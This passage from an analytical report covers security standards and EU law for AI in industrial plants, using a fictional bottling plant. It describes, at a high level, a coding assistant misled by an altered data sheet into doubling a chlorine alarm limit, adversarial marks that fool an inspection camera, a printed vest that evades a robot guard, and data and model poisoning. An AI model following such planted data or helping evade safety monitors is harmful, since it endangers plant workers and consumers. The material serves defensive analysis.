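People who work on plant security disagree about how much AI changes it. In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Labs quotes Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, who thinks a plant following IEC 62443 should have little risk from embedded AI. Zones and conduits block whatever the owner has not explicitly allowed, including an AI product's attempts to contact the outside world. Others in the article want additional safeguards. Mike Carr of the security company Xona Systems recommends isolating AI tools from direct access to production equipment and having people approve changes, and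 Shahzad Khan of Yokogawa suggests one-way connections or an intermediary between AI and the control network.

Reynolds is right about an assistant that contacts an unapproved server. His argument doesn't reach the altered data sheet, which used only permitted routes.

A better argument for relying on permissions and approval is that plants already let fallible people, including outside contractors, change controller programs, and manage the risk with accounts, reviews and backups. An assistant can have narrower rights than any contractor. Even without write access, it can still influence the controller, because an engineer can copy a poisoned line from a chat window, and then no log connects that line to the model. Write access also lets the assistant compile and test its own work, which catches some of the errors that Chen and colleagues counted.

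The first argument against write access is that human reviewers may miss harmful changes. CODESYS, which sells the add-on, writes that AI-generated changes are regularly too complex for human review alone to validate reliably. If one reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes, two equally careful reviewers working independently would both miss only 1%. But if both read the model's summary instead of the code, they will tend to miss the same changes, and the second approval will add little protection. The comparison with contractors also fails at scale, because a forged data sheet might deceive one contractor, whereas a hundred plants using the same model could all make the same change in the same week.

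Human approval is much more useful when the approver can see the change without the model's help. For a project file, a Git comparison would show the doubled alarm limit as one altered line, and an engineer who had asked only for a new pump should question it. Live commands are harder to check this way because a forced variable takes effect at once and there may be no file to compare.

The bottler could therefore let the assistant edit a copy of the project and run it on a simulated controller. An engineer would then read the changed lines and download the program from a workstation that the assistant can't operate. For chlorine dosing, this precaution is worth losing the convenience that CODESYS added in November. The nine agencies' OT guidance also warns against leaving safety decisions to language models. When commissioning a new conveyor, by contrast, the assistant could download, test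 and correct its own code, which may save days of work. If the line is empty, hardwired stops are in place and nobody is near the machine, the worst likely outcome is a jammed belt.

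## The nine-agency guidance on AI in operational technology

CSF 2.0 and IEC 62443 give a plant little help in deciding when to stop relying on a model. The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with seven partner agencies on 3 December 2025 gives more help. It is voluntary and intended for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The nine agencies come from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

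The guidance's four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a particular use in OT makes sense, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe practices. Much of the advice is ordinary good practice, such as access control, staff training and testing away from production. The guidance adds most to CSF 2.0 and IEC 62443 on what vendors disclose, which way data flow, and what happens when the AI fails.

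### Disclosure, off switches and outbound data

The agencies want buyers to negotiate contracts in which OT vendors give explicit details of any AI features. Vendors should also provide a bill of materials, explain where the models run, and say whether the product works without a constant internet connection. The quality manager whose camera had an undisclosed model could copy these points into a contract. IEC 62443-4-2 would not have required the supplier to disclose the model.

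Vendors should also notify customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to the usual disclosure of vulnerabilities. In the case of the generator model that missed failures at low load, the supplier first had to decide under IEC 62443-4-1 whether the weakness was a security issue. Under the agencies' wording, it would tell customers either way. A contract would still need a more precise trigger, because every model gives bad advice occasionally. The buyer might ask for notice of any operating condition that at least doubles the miss rate.

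Contracts should also specify when certain AI features can be disabled or enabled, and give the operator control over this. How useful that control is depends on what still works when a feature is off. If the bottler disables the engineers' assistant, the engineers write controller code as they did before. If it disables the camera's neural network, nothing inspects the bottles unless the firmware still contains the old 40-pixel rule. The switch also needs protection, because an intruder in the water treatment room could use it to turn off the anomaly detector.

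CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no persistent access into the OT network. Where data have to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfers and audited staging buffers. This default is stricter than IEC 62443, which lets an owner approve a conduit in either direction. It suits the maintenance program, which only needs to receive readings and show a technician a warning, but not an assistant that downloads programs to controllers. Those programs have to travel inward, as do new model weights.

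### When to return to conventional control

IEC 62443-4-2 requires a preset output when a component can no longer operate normally, but a fooled or outdated model appears to operate normally. The agencies therefore recommend performance and safety thresholds below which the plant goes back to a non-AI system. They also want failsafe mechanisms that return AI-enabled processes to traditional automation or manual control.

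Performance is hard to measure during production because nobody knows which bottles are chipped. The bottler could send 20 chipped test bottles past the camera every shift and switch to manual inspection if it misses two or more. A camera that normally catches 99% of chipped bottles would fail this test by chance 1.7% of the time, or about once every 20 days with three shifts a day. If its catch rate dropped to 80%, it would fail 93% of the time. The test would not detect an attack that works only on marked bottles.

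The fallback also needs enough capacity. The line fills ten bottles a second, so if an inspector needs one second per bottle, the bottler needs ten inspectors or must run the line at a tenth of its speed. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses. An occasional shift without the camera would show whether the fallback works.

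The agencies write that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new failure states. They want operators to add these, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI, to existing safety and incident procedures. The guidance doesn't provide a list, but one for the bottling plant might begin like this:

| Failure state | Example | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The anomaly detector's server stops | Operators check the tank levels by hand |
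| Late output | The camera's verdict arrives after the bottle has passed the air jet | The belt stops |
| Wrong but plausible output | The detector reports normal operation while chlorine rises | A fixed alarm on a separate sensor sounds |
| Correct output that staff misread | A technician treats a low failure score as proof that a compressor is sound | The technician takes a second measurement |

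Wrong but plausible output is the hardest failure to plan for because nothing in the AI system triggers a response, so the plant needs a sensor or a routine that works whether or not anyone suspects the model.

### Language models and functional safety

The agencies' firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reason is reliability. A language model can invent a plausible answer, and it can give different answers to the same question because its engineers usually build in some randomness. Its reasoning is also hard to audit. The agencies add that people are ultimately responsible for safety, whatever tools they use.

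The agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65*, gives the standard definition of functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. In the water treatment room, a device that stops the dosing pump when chlorine reaches a limit performs a safety function. Belliardi is the secretary of TC 65, the IEC committee for industrial automation, but he presented these slides in a personal capacity at a NIST workshop in May 2026.

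The warning clearly covers a language model that decides in the moment whether to stop the pump. It less clearly covers an assistant that drafts the program containing the limit, since a fixed program then makes the decision. It probably should cover the assistant too, unless an engineer has checked the limit against an independent source. Whoever sets the limit largely decides when the pump will stop, and an assistant that follows an altered data sheet could double that limit.

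The warning does not exclude all AI from safety work. The agencies define AI broadly enough to include conventional controller logic and some of the dedicated systems that bring a process to a safe state. One possible use they list is small predictive models in PLCs that help maintain a known safe state. They therefore do not rule out a neural network in a safety role, but they caution that AI may not meet the rigorous safety standards such a role requires.

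The main standard is IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. At SIL 2, a safety function that the plant rarely needs may fail, on average, between once in 1,000 demands and once in 100. SILs concern dangerous failures and are separate from the security levels in IEC 62443, which concern attackers.

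Testing alone can support such a figure only with a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100 demands, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. For one in 1,000, the upper limit for SIL 3, the tester needs about 3,000. The tests also have to resemble real demands, and an attacker picks inputs that don't. For conventional software, IEC 61508 relies mainly on prescribed development methods instead of failure counts. That approach works better for code that someone can review than for a model's weights.

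Newer documents address AI more directly. Belliardi lists a published technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and a three-part standard in progress, ISO/IEC 22440, with requirements, guidance and examples. A third edition of IEC 61508 is also in progress. Until these are ready, the simplest approach is to keep the safety function out of the model, for example by wiring a separate chlorine sensor directly to the pump's shut-off. The assistant can then make a serious mistake without overdosing the water, as long as it can't change the shut-off limit.

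That condition is a security requirement. Similarly, a draft of the new IEC 62443-1-1 quoted by Belliardi states that an automation system can't count as safe if it isn't secure. IEC is also developing a framework, TS 63069, to reconcile safety and security requirements.

### Targets for a fictional generator

To illustrate the decision to adopt AI, CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional organisation considering predictive maintenance for an industrial generator. The organisation wants 30 days' warning of failures, the same period as in the generator supplier's model. Some of its requirements are much easier to test than others.

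| Requirement or target | Testable as written? | What a buyer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect potential failures 30 days ahead | Partly | The share of failures to detect |
| Protect data in transit and at rest; log access and changes | Yes | The encryption methods |
| Stay within 80% of network bandwidth | Yes | The period over which to measure |
| Process large datasets in near-real time | No | A maximum delay |
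| Detect failures reliably | No | A minimum recall, including under a stated attack |
| Keep erroneous alarms rare and actionable | No | A maximum number per generator per year |
| Cut downtime by 25% | Only over years | A baseline and a measurement period |
| Cut maintenance costs by 15% | Yes | A check that nobody skipped necessary work |
| Improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10% | Partly | Whether this means 10% or ten percentage points |

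Engineers can test the requirements for data and networks because they already know how to measure them, but the requirements for the model's behaviour mostly depend on vague words such as "reliable" and "rare". A program that issued a warning every day would give 30 days' notice of every failure, even if most of its warnings were false. Elsewhere, the agencies partly address this problem by advising operators to learn a system's expected false positives and false negatives and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

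The downtime target is numeric but hard to test. The supplier's 400 generators had 60 failures in three years, or 20 a year. If downtime is proportional to failures, a 25% cut means 15 a year. Chance alone typically moves the yearly count by four or five, so a useless model would appear to meet the target in roughly one year out of five. The supplier would need more than five years of records both before and after installation to detect a real cut of this size at two standard deviations, and an owner with one generator could never measure it.

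Cost is easier to measure but can make a bad model look good. If a model never issued a warning and staff therefore cut back on maintenance, costs would fall at once. Because failures are so rare, most owners would not notice the problem for a long time. The fictional organisation also names only premature replacement as the risk of a faulty model. It doesn't mention a missed failure, which would usually be worse for a standby generator and is what a saboteur would want.

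The NSA's announcement of the guidance advises operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). This generator's operator would have to make that judgement years before the data could support it. A trial on recorded failures would provide evidence sooner, but only about the kinds of failure in the recordings.

### Does OT lack its own AI standards?

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, current international AI standards are broadly geared towards IT environments, and a lack of OT standards makes compliance harder. This is mostly right for security but too sweeping for AI standards in general.

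There are at least two exceptions. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023) is a technical report on AI in the instrumentation, control and electrical systems of nuclear sites. It surveys applications and proposes a dedicated series of standards, so it mainly prepares for later work. iTeh's *WG 12* describes IEC 63270-1:2025, which covers predictive maintenance in industrial automation, including the structure of its functions and the data it needs. A generator supplier could use that standard to organise its product, but neither the report nor the standard sets security requirements for learned models.

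TC 65 has an ad hoc group on AI in industrial automation, and IEC is developing IEC 63718, a series on industrial software agents with five parts planned so far. Belliardi writes that this series needs to consider security and functional safety from the start. New editions of the main IEC 62443 parts are also under way, mostly in liaison with ISA99, the ISA committee for IEC 62443. These include the parts on whole systems, development processes and components.

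Belliardi's reasons for wanting AI-specific work apply well to the plant's products. Incidents may not be reproducible, patching one component may be impossible without retraining a model, and agents can change roles, while IEC 62443 assigns duties by role. The missing standards he lists include those for tests, evaluations, terminology, and support for logging and auditing. He considers security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI more urgent than the functional safety work, and further behind.

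A new standards committee on AI in manufacturing, F50, held its founding meeting in June 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing Systems*, a workshop announcement from CESMII, a US institute for smart manufacturing. CESMII says that most of the standards questions are still open.

### The ETSI baseline

In the meantime, the nine agencies refer readers to three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The most important is TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI. ETSI (2025) describes it as 13 principles, which expand into 72 trackable principles, across five phases from design to end of life. ETSI published the successor to TS 104 223, European Standard EN 304 223, in the same month as the agencies' guidance, so a new contract should cite the newer standard.

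Several provisions address problems that the plant's products raised under IEC 62443. In the table, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Provision in EN 304 223 | Wording | Use in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and AI failure | Shall | An altered bottle is within scope |
| Tell operators about AI threats that the developer cannot resolve | Shall | The generator supplier reports weaknesses that remain after retraining |
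| Tell users before updating a model | Shall | A cloud supplier cannot silently replace the maintenance model |
| Release hashes, or digital fingerprints, of model components supplied to others | Shall | The bottler can check the camera's network file |
| Treat a major AI update as a new version and test it again | Should | New weights get their own security evaluation |
| Be able to restore a known good state | Should | The bottler can reload the last approved network |

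ETSI's provision on adversarial attacks goes well beyond the input validation requirement in IEC 62443-4-2. But ETSI does not specify how well a system must perform under attack, so a supplier and a buyer can still disagree about what "withstand" means. Even with ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, an assessor would have to decide which marks and lighting conditions to test a camera with.

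The standard also confirms the agencies' complaint about IT. It has provisions on human oversight and disaster recovery, but none on physical processes or on a return to conventional control. Restoring a known good state is not the same as returning to conventional control, since the bottler could reload an approved network and still have no other way to inspect bottles. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) gives examples from the implementation guide, including a hospital chatbot, a fraud detection system and a law firm's research tool, but none of them is industrial.

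### Ordinary software, or a separate baseline?

Security guidance differs on how much special treatment AI needs. In a footnote, CISA and ASD's ACSC state that AI systems are software systems, and that a bill of materials for AI has the same minimum elements as any other. ISA (2025), announcing a position paper on industrial AI, calls ISA/IEC 62443 a flexible and comprehensive framework for current and emerging vulnerabilities. By contrast, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) justifies a separate baseline by citing data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and differences in how organisations manage data.

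The agencies, ISA and ETSI disagree less than they appear to. The agencies also say that AI brings its own risks, and ISA acknowledges attack routes unique to AI. ETSI treats AI security as part of cybersecurity and ties several provisions to existing software practice. A supplier that follows its usual process might still overlook the extra work these risks require. A careful reader can interpret the IEC 62443-4-1 requirement on outside components as covering customers' readings, but a supplier under time pressure probably won't.

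With a separate baseline, however, a small camera maker might face a second audit that repeats much of the first and includes provisions about prompts that are irrelevant to its product. For the bottler, the cheapest solution is probably to keep IEC 62443 as the basis of its contracts and add the agencies' clauses on disclosure and fallback and the few ETSI provisions that fill a gap. The bottler would still lack test methods, which neither side of the debate has yet produced for industrial products.

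### Reactions from vendors and operators

The published reactions came mainly from security vendors and were favourable. Sivesind (2025) collected four in *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT*. Hugh Carroll of Fortinet called the guidance "much-needed". April Lenhard of Qualys said AI should help monitor critical infrastructure but not act unsupervised. James Maude of BeyondTrust focused on remote access and removing standing privileges. The fourth reaction came from Darktrace. Both Darktrace and Fortinet contributed to the guidance, so their approval is weak evidence of its quality.

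Marcus Fowler of Darktrace Federal welcomed the guidance's caution about language models but called a shift from static thresholds to behaviour-based oversight essential. Darktrace has a commercial interest in that shift because it sells products that learn normal behaviour. The claim is also debatable, since the experiments on water testbeds give a plant good reason to keep its static thresholds as well.

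Operators have said much less in public. The agencies credit the oil company BP and some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations as contributors, but do not report their individual views. It is therefore hard to know whether operators find the advice affordable to follow.

### Zero trust in OT

In April 2026, CISA and four other US government bodies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, a guide to applying zero trust. This approach assumes an intruder is already inside the network and keeps checking every user and device. The guide follows the six functions of CSF 2.0 and aims for consistency with IEC 62443. It doesn't discuss AI, although CISA had co-written the AI guidance less than five months earlier. Much of the advice still applies to AI products, as the right-hand column shows.

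| Function | Advice for OT | Possible use for the plant's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Authorise and oversee third-party access | The camera maker connects only for an approved model update |
| Identify | Review changes for engineering, safety and operational effects; back up before and after | New weights go through the same review as a PLC program |
| Protect | Set read and write permissions for individual values in a PLC | The assistant can read the chlorine level but not change the alarm limit |
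| Detect | Compare activity with a statistical baseline or with a specification of valid behaviour | Physical rules run beside the anomaly detector |
| Respond | Decide in advance when to isolate systems and who may do it | The night operator may disconnect the assistant |
| Recover | Keep tested backups and engineering documents | The plant can rebuild its controls without the assistant |

Permissions for individual values are especially useful because they control access more finely than zones do. The treatment zone's PLC contains both harmless readings and dangerous settings, so letting the assistant into the zone should not give it access to everything there. Many older controllers can't enforce permissions for individual values. For equipment with limited access controls, CISA recommends compensating measures such as segmentation and separate monitoring.

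The guide also supports having a fallback. It advises owners to design each network segment to depend as little as possible on outside networks for critical functions. A filling line that stops whenever the camera loses its cloud connection would not meet that aim. The learning period for a statistical baseline has to include every operating mode, so the bottler's detector should collect data during cleaning, start-up and maintenance before anyone relies on its alarms.

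Support for zero trust in OT extends beyond government. In its blog post *Zero Trust in OT*, the vendor Nozomi Networks describes a maturing consensus and cites a 2024 ISA paper on achieving zero-trust outcomes through ISA/IEC 62443. But zero trust mainly checks whether a user or device should have access, so it would not stop the altered data sheet.

CISA also insists on emergency access, because strict controls must not stop operators from making a process safe. It suggests short-lived, closely audited emergency accounts. The bottler should reserve these accounts for people. If the assistant could use one, a forged emergency message might get it past the limits on its normal account.

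## European law on industrial products that contain AI

Suppliers can refuse the nine agencies' clauses on disclosure and fallback because the guidance is voluntary, but they have to follow EU law to sell in the EU. Three laws matter most for the bottling plant's products. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for nearly everything with a data connection, the AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, and the Machinery Regulation covers machine safety. None of them requires suppliers to follow IEC 62443, but a European version of the standard may become the easiest way to demonstrate compliance with the CRA.

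| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities under the CRA |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| August 2027 | Forecast publication of the amendments to EN IEC 62443-4-1 and 4-2 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | The CRA applies in full |
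| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. *Draft standard prEN 40000-1-3*, an article by the product-safety consultancy IBF Solutions, gives machines, connected devices and pure software as examples. The camera, the anomaly detector and the assistant's add-on would normally be covered. So would the generator supplier's box, along with its cloud model if the box needs that model to perform one of its functions. Medical devices, cars and a few other products are exempt because they have their own rules.

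In their slides, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC (2026) divide a manufacturer's obligations into those for design and development and those for maintenance. During design, the manufacturer assesses the risks and builds the product with a level of security appropriate to them. Part I of the CRA's Annex I lists 13 specific requirements, which apply according to the risk assessment. They include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, integrity of data and programs, a small attack surface and the ability to install security updates. Part II covers vulnerability handling. The manufacturer must provide security updates throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years.

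The first of the 13 requirements is the hardest to apply to a learned model. Manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which the CRA defines as those an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. For the bottling camera, a mark that got chipped bottles past it on a working line would meet that definition, but laboratory attacks on stored photographs probably wouldn't. The distinction between digital and physical attacks, which IEC 62443-4-2 does not make, therefore has some legal importance under the CRA.

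The reporting duty already applies, even to products sold before it began. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. Reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a neural network's susceptibility to marked bottles. However, the camera maker would need reliable evidence of an attack before it had to report one, and a fooled camera leaves very little evidence.

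### Presumption of conformity

A supplier may find it difficult to prove that its product has an "appropriate" level of security. EU product law deals with this through harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the standards bodies to write a standard, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the product. A supplier may use another method but must then prove that the product meets those requirements.

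The value of the presumption depends on the type of product. Most manufacturers can assess their own products under the CRA with or without a harmonised standard. Manufacturers of some "important" products, such as routers, can do so only if they apply a harmonised standard, a common specification or a suitable certification scheme. Other important products, including firewalls and intrusion detection systems, need an outside assessor or a certificate. The bottler's anomaly detector might belong in this last group, although it looks for attacks in tank levels rather than network traffic.

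In a webinar announcement, CEN-CENELEC (2025) described a plan to adapt the European edition of IEC 62443 to the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The plan covers Parts 4-1 and 4-2 and leads to six further standards for important products, including VPNs, routers and firewalls.

### The draft amendment to EN IEC 62443-4-2

CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (February 2026) is the draft amendment to the component requirements. It rewrites most of them and adds to each a rule for when the requirement applies, a list of recommended evidence, and acceptance criteria for each security level. It also adds a compulsory evaluation method and 22 security test modules. Several changes affect learned models, although CENELEC did not write them with models in mind.

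| Change | Effect on a product with a learned model |
|---|---|
| Requirements for particular types of device become general | From SL 2, a software product such as the maintenance program must verify its updates too |
| CR 3.4 recommends a list of information that needs no integrity check, with reasons | A supplier that leaves out the weights or the reject threshold has to explain why |
| CR 3.5 tests resilience against invalid input | A normal picture of an altered bottle is valid input |
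| CR 3.6 asks for deterministic behaviour from each output | A fooled network that makes the same mistake every time could pass |
| CR 7.9, a new requirement, covers resetting a component | The supplier should specify whether a reset deletes a network that the plant retrained |

The new evidence for CR 3.4 is an improvement because a camera maker can currently leave the weights off the list of checked files without anyone noticing.

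The draft doesn't mention AI or machine learning in its definitions, abbreviations, bibliography, list of threats or revised requirements CR 3.4 to CR 3.7. The threats include tampering with data that a product stores, transmits or processes. That description covers replacing the camera's network but not mislabelling photographs before the camera existed, because the mislabelling happened outside the product.

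The formal enquiry on the draft amendment to IEC 62443-4-2 closed on 5 June 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, opened a project for the German version on 17 July 2026. The amendment's catalogue entry gives 8 August 2027 as the forecast publication date. CEN-CENELEC's webinar announcement had called it "A11:2026", implying publication in 2026, so it has slipped by at least several months. If the forecast holds, suppliers will have about four months between publication and the CRA's full application. The Commission must also cite the amended standard before it creates a presumption of conformity.

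iTeh Standards gives a forecast date of 23 August 2027 for the matching amendment to Part 4-1. The amendment adds security risk management as a separate practice, a procedure for deciding which product requirements apply, and a template for recording those decisions. None of its headings mentions learned models. CENELEC intends the amended 4-2 to refer to this amendment. The 4-2 draft requires every component to be developed under the Part 4-1 process, so a supplier who wants the presumption of conformity would have to follow Part 4-1 as well.

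For the CRA's general duty to provide security appropriate to the risks, the 4-2 draft relies on the Part 4-1 procedure for deciding which requirements apply. Evasion using altered bottles will therefore probably be considered only if the camera maker's own risk assessment includes it, as with the current evaluation method.

The table linking the 4-2 draft to the CRA covers only Part I of Annex I, so the amended standard would give no presumption of conformity for vulnerability handling. CEN is drafting two standards that could help. *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025) covers general principles and has a forecast date of 28 February 2027. A companion draft with the same main title, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026), covers vulnerability handling. The Part 4-1 amendment includes mappings to both drafts.

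### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 is much more explicit about attacks on models than the CRA's essential requirements are. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the following:

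- Data poisoning.
- Model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training, such as the generator supplier's published vibration model.
- Adversarial examples, which the Act also calls model evasion.
- Confidentiality attacks, which would include data extraction and model theft.
- Model flaws.

Article 15's list of attacks doesn't name prompt injection, though it would often count as an attempt to alter outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. Like ETSI's baseline, the article sets no figure for resistance to attack. It requires suppliers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so the buyer of a safety system should at least receive its recall rate when it is not under attack.

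The detail is planned to come from prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. A draft gives no presumption of conformity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites the delayed preparation of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A supplier should therefore check that the Commission has cited prEN 18282 in the Official Journal before relying on it. Until then, the supplier has to put together its own evidence, for example from attack tests like those on MVTec AD.

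The 2026 amendments to the AI Act changed when Article 15 applies and which products it covers, but not its text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks every addition and deletion in the Act.

### Which industrial products are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including use as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 6(1) covers products already subject to EU safety laws. A learned component of such a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment.

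The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still is, regardless of how the supplier describes it.

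The bottling camera shows how these two rules can conflict. Its supplier would describe it as quality control, but people may swallow glass if it fails, so under the second rule it is arguably a safety component. It probably still isn't high-risk, because a camera that sorts bottles doesn't normally require a third-party assessment. The maintenance program optimises performance and the assistant helps users, so neither is likely to be a safety component. The AI Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, and this exclusion probably covers the anomaly detector. The plant could own four learned products and have no high-risk system under Article 15, even though attackers could target all four.

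A supplier also has to consider products that protect people more directly, such as the three controllers below. Each contains a learned model that triggers a shutdown when it detects danger.

| Learned safety controller | Route into the high-risk category | How Article 15 applies | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard that stops a palletising robot when a person enters its cell | Machinery Regulation | Indirectly, through new machinery requirements | 2 August 2028 |
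| Pressure cut-off on a steam boiler | Pressure equipment law | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Chlorine cut-off in a town's waterworks | Annex III, supply of water | Directly | 2 December 2027 |

According to the National Law Review, the original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, so the waterworks gained 16 months. A chlorine cut-off in the bottler's treatment room may fall outside Annex III, because the bottler treats water for its drinks and doesn't supply it to the public.

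If the boiler supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a model before August 2028, it can also keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new rules. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, but it is unclear whether retraining the network would count as one. If it does, a supplier that retrains the network to fix a weakness could face a full conformity assessment, even though the CRA requires it to handle vulnerabilities without delay.

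### A robot guard under the Machinery Regulation

Suppose the bottler buys the robot guard in 2027. A camera monitors the cell where the robot stacks crates, and a neural network in the controller stops the robot when it recognises a person. A worker tired of the stoppages prints a pattern on a vest so that the network fails to recognise anyone wearing it. As with marks on bottles, such a pattern is possible but hard to keep working in real conditions.

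If the guard misses one entry in 10,000 when people wear ordinary clothes and one in three when they wear the vest, then 1,000 entries a year would lead to one miss every ten years without the vest and about 333 a year with it.

The laws apply to the guard as follows.

1. The controller has a network port, so the CRA covers it. If it goes on sale after 11 December 2027, it must meet all the essential requirements. Before then, only the reporting duty applies.
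2. Its intended purpose is to protect people, so it is a safety component under the AI Act.
3. The Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. If the guard fits that description, it is high-risk.
4. The European Union moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act in July 2026, so Article 15 doesn't apply to the guard directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 and several others. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

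The third step is open to dispute. A network that keeps learning on site plainly has evolving behaviour, but the supplier could argue that a network whose weights never change after training does not. If that argument succeeds, the guard is treated like other devices that detect people, for which manufacturers can carry out their own assessment if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. It would then be less clear whether the guard is high-risk.

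The Machinery Regulation matters well before 2028 because it replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (CECheck, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*). It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the risk justifies it. Protective devices must also not be easy to bypass. These rules don't mention adversarial examples, but they apply quite well to the vest. The bypass rule is especially useful because a supplier might argue that an employee with permission to enter the cell is not one of the "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15 of the AI Act.

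The outcome for this product therefore probably depends on the machinery rules, whether or not it carries the high-risk label. If a cheap printed vest reliably defeats the guard, the supplier will struggle to show that the guard is hard to bypass. A pattern that works only from one angle under one lamp would be weaker evidence against the supplier's claim.

It is hard to say how much protection the future machinery requirements will add. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, points out that the legislator wanted to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that their effectiveness depends on what the Commission writes. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a harmonised standard under the AI Act can also give a presumption of conformity for high-risk AI in machinery. prEN 18282 could therefore become relevant to the guard as well as the waterworks if the Commission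 cites it.

### How far the CRA counts for Article 15

A supplier of the waterworks cut-off would like to do the security work once. The amended AI Act seems to allow this. Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the CRA also complies with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. There are three conditions:

1. The product meets the essential requirements in Part I of the CRA's Annex I.
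2. The manufacturer's vulnerability handling meets Part II.
3. The declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 requires.

A supplier might read this generously and conclude that it can comply without testing the model by attacking it. It would follow the amended IEC 62443-4-2 to gain a presumption that it meets Part I, deal with Part II separately, and sign a declaration that also mentions Article 15.

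The third condition makes that reading hard to defend. If meeting Parts I and II were enough, there would be no reason to require a separate demonstration. The preamble to the 2026 amendments also limits the shortcut to requirements that the declaration covers. The CRA's preamble says the risk assessment for a high-risk AI product should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The supplier therefore needs evidence about attacks on the model, but can put it in its CRA file instead of writing a second file.

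Enforcement is the weak point, because the AI Act normally lets suppliers assess their own systems for critical-infrastructure uses under Annex III. The same company designs the cut-off, decides which attacks are relevant, tests for them and signs the declaration. An authority might not examine the evidence until something has gone wrong.

The shortcut also covers only cybersecurity. The supplier must still meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and faults. If chlorine readings drift as a sensor ages and the model stops detecting an overdose, the CRA declaration doesn't show compliance with those requirements.

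The shortcut isn't directly available for the robot guard because Article 42 is not among the few provisions of the AI Act that still apply to machinery. The Commission could include an equivalent in the new machinery requirements but doesn't have to.

### Passing the amended 4-2 and failing on adversarial examples

The robot guard could meet the amended component requirements and still fail to detect the vest. The reasons are the same as for the bottling camera: the network file is genuine, the picture is valid and the controller detects no fault.

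The new test modules would probably miss the problem too. Scanners look for outdated software, default passwords and known vulnerabilities. Fuzzing tools send invalid, unexpected or random data and watch for crashes and other abnormal behaviour, but as the calculation for the bottling camera showed, random changes to a picture reveal very little about deliberate ones. Another module checks that the software bill of materials includes every component found in the product's executable files, so it wouldn't cover a file of weights, which isn't executable.

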